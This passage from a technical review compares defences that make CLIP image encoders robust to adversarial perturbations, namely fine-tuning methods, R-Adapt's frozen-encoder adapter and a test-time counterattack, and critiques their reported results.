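| SAFT | L2 on attention maps | PGD, 1/255 | 55.27 / 35.35 | 58.68 / 17.88 | 37.42 / 27.54 |

Only basic AdvFLYP drops the proximity term altogether. It beats PMG-AFT by one point under attack and matches its clean accuracy, so better text can replace a KL penalty. But better text doesn't replace FARE's penalty on clean images, where FARE is five points more accurate than AdvFLYP.

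SAFT's lead over TGA-ZSR is less secure than it appears in the table, at 3.9 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy also varied erratically when Zhang's group tried one to ten descriptions per class on TinyImageNet and three other datasets. Averaged over three runs, it was 50.3% with one description, 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. Half of the ten settings scored below plain TGA-ZSR's 47.1%. If richer descriptions caused the gain, accuracy would probably change more smoothly with their number. The group also chose five descriptions using datasets that appear in the final results.

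When trained on ImageNet, PMG-AFT was more robust than the better of two SAFT variants (32.78% against 31.67%) but had far lower clean accuracy (54.99% against 63.69%). SAFT needs 38.8 GB of graphics memory, compared with 21.3 GB for TGA-ZSR, and its epochs take 40% longer. SAFT also has a reported ten-point robustness lead over FARE on ViT-L/14, but on three datasets in that comparison its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy to two decimals, which looks like a copying error.

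### Changing little or nothing in the encoder

If fine-tuning causes forgetting, one option is to skip it. Nie's group looked for the layers that make an encoder robust by replacing layers of the original CLIP with those from FARE, starting at the input. On Caltech256 under AutoAttack at 4/255, replacing only the patch embedding layer raised accuracy from 0% to 55.0%, and adding the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. On flower species, replacing later layers as well lowered both clean and robust accuracy. If this holds, a layer-wise distance limit should be loose in the first block and tight after it.

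Their method, R-Adapt, freezes CLIP and imitates the two early changes. A Gaussian filter blurs out the finest detail of the image. A fixed set of vectors, the anchor, then replaces most or all of the first attention module's output. The anchor can be the module's output for a plain white image, which requires no training, or the output of a robust encoder such as FARE. The best version trains the anchor on 2,000 attacked ImageNet photographs and mixes it with the normal output, with weights of 0.8 for the anchor and 0.2 for the normal output.

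This version averaged 67.0% clean accuracy over 16 datasets, against 69.8% for CLIP and 56.2% for FARE. The clean result is credible because nearly all of CLIP is intact, but the filter and the anchor together lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% on dishes and from 54.8% to 45.6% on satellite images. When Nie's group tested the two parts separately, the anchor lowered accuracy more than the filter on both datasets. On satellite images, accuracy was 42.2% with the anchor alone and 52.0% with the filter alone.

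The robustness results are hard to believe. R-Adapt kept 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, but FARE also kept 52.8%, almost all of its clean accuracy. Schlarmann's group saw FARE fall from 61.1% to 32.4% at this budget, and Waseda and colleagues saw the published ViT-L/14 weights fall from 54.5% to 25.5%. In the tests by Nie's group, raising the budget of the C&W attack from 1/255 to 4/255 changed FARE's accuracy by only 0.1 points. One would expect results this flat if the attack images had been made against undefended CLIP and then shown to the other encoders. The blur filter alone scored 57.5% on Caltech256, although an attacker can easily run gradients through a blur. The layer-swapping experiments behind the case for early layers used the same kind of test, so they need repeating with attacks aimed at each modified encoder.

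Test-time counterattacks leave every weight unchanged and alter the incoming image. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that attacked images are oddly stable. A little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. The defence adds noise $n$ to the test image and computes

$$\tau=\frac{\|f_0(x+n)-f_0(x)\|_2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}.$$

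If τ is at least 0.2, the image is treated as clean and the noise is the only change made to it. Otherwise, two PGD steps push its embedding as far as possible from where it started, within a perturbation limit of 4/255. FARE's training attack maximises a similar distance, but the aim here is to move an image away from the wrong class. The final perturbation is a weighted average over the steps, with about 87% of the weight on the last.

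The method needs no training data and works with any system built on CLIP's existing embeddings, but it adds computation to every prediction. An image that triggers the counterattack takes about four forward and two backward passes, compared with one forward pass for ordinary classification. The group report gains on 16 datasets over older test-time defences adapted to CLIP, with little harm to clean accuracy, and further gains when they add the counterattack to an adversarially fine-tuned encoder.

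The attacker in the main setting raises CLIP's classification loss without accounting for the defence. The paper notes that attacks designed around earlier test-time defences have broken them. An attacker could add τ to the attack's objective and look for a misclassified image whose embedding moves normally under noise. The defence would then treat the image as clean and leave it unchanged.
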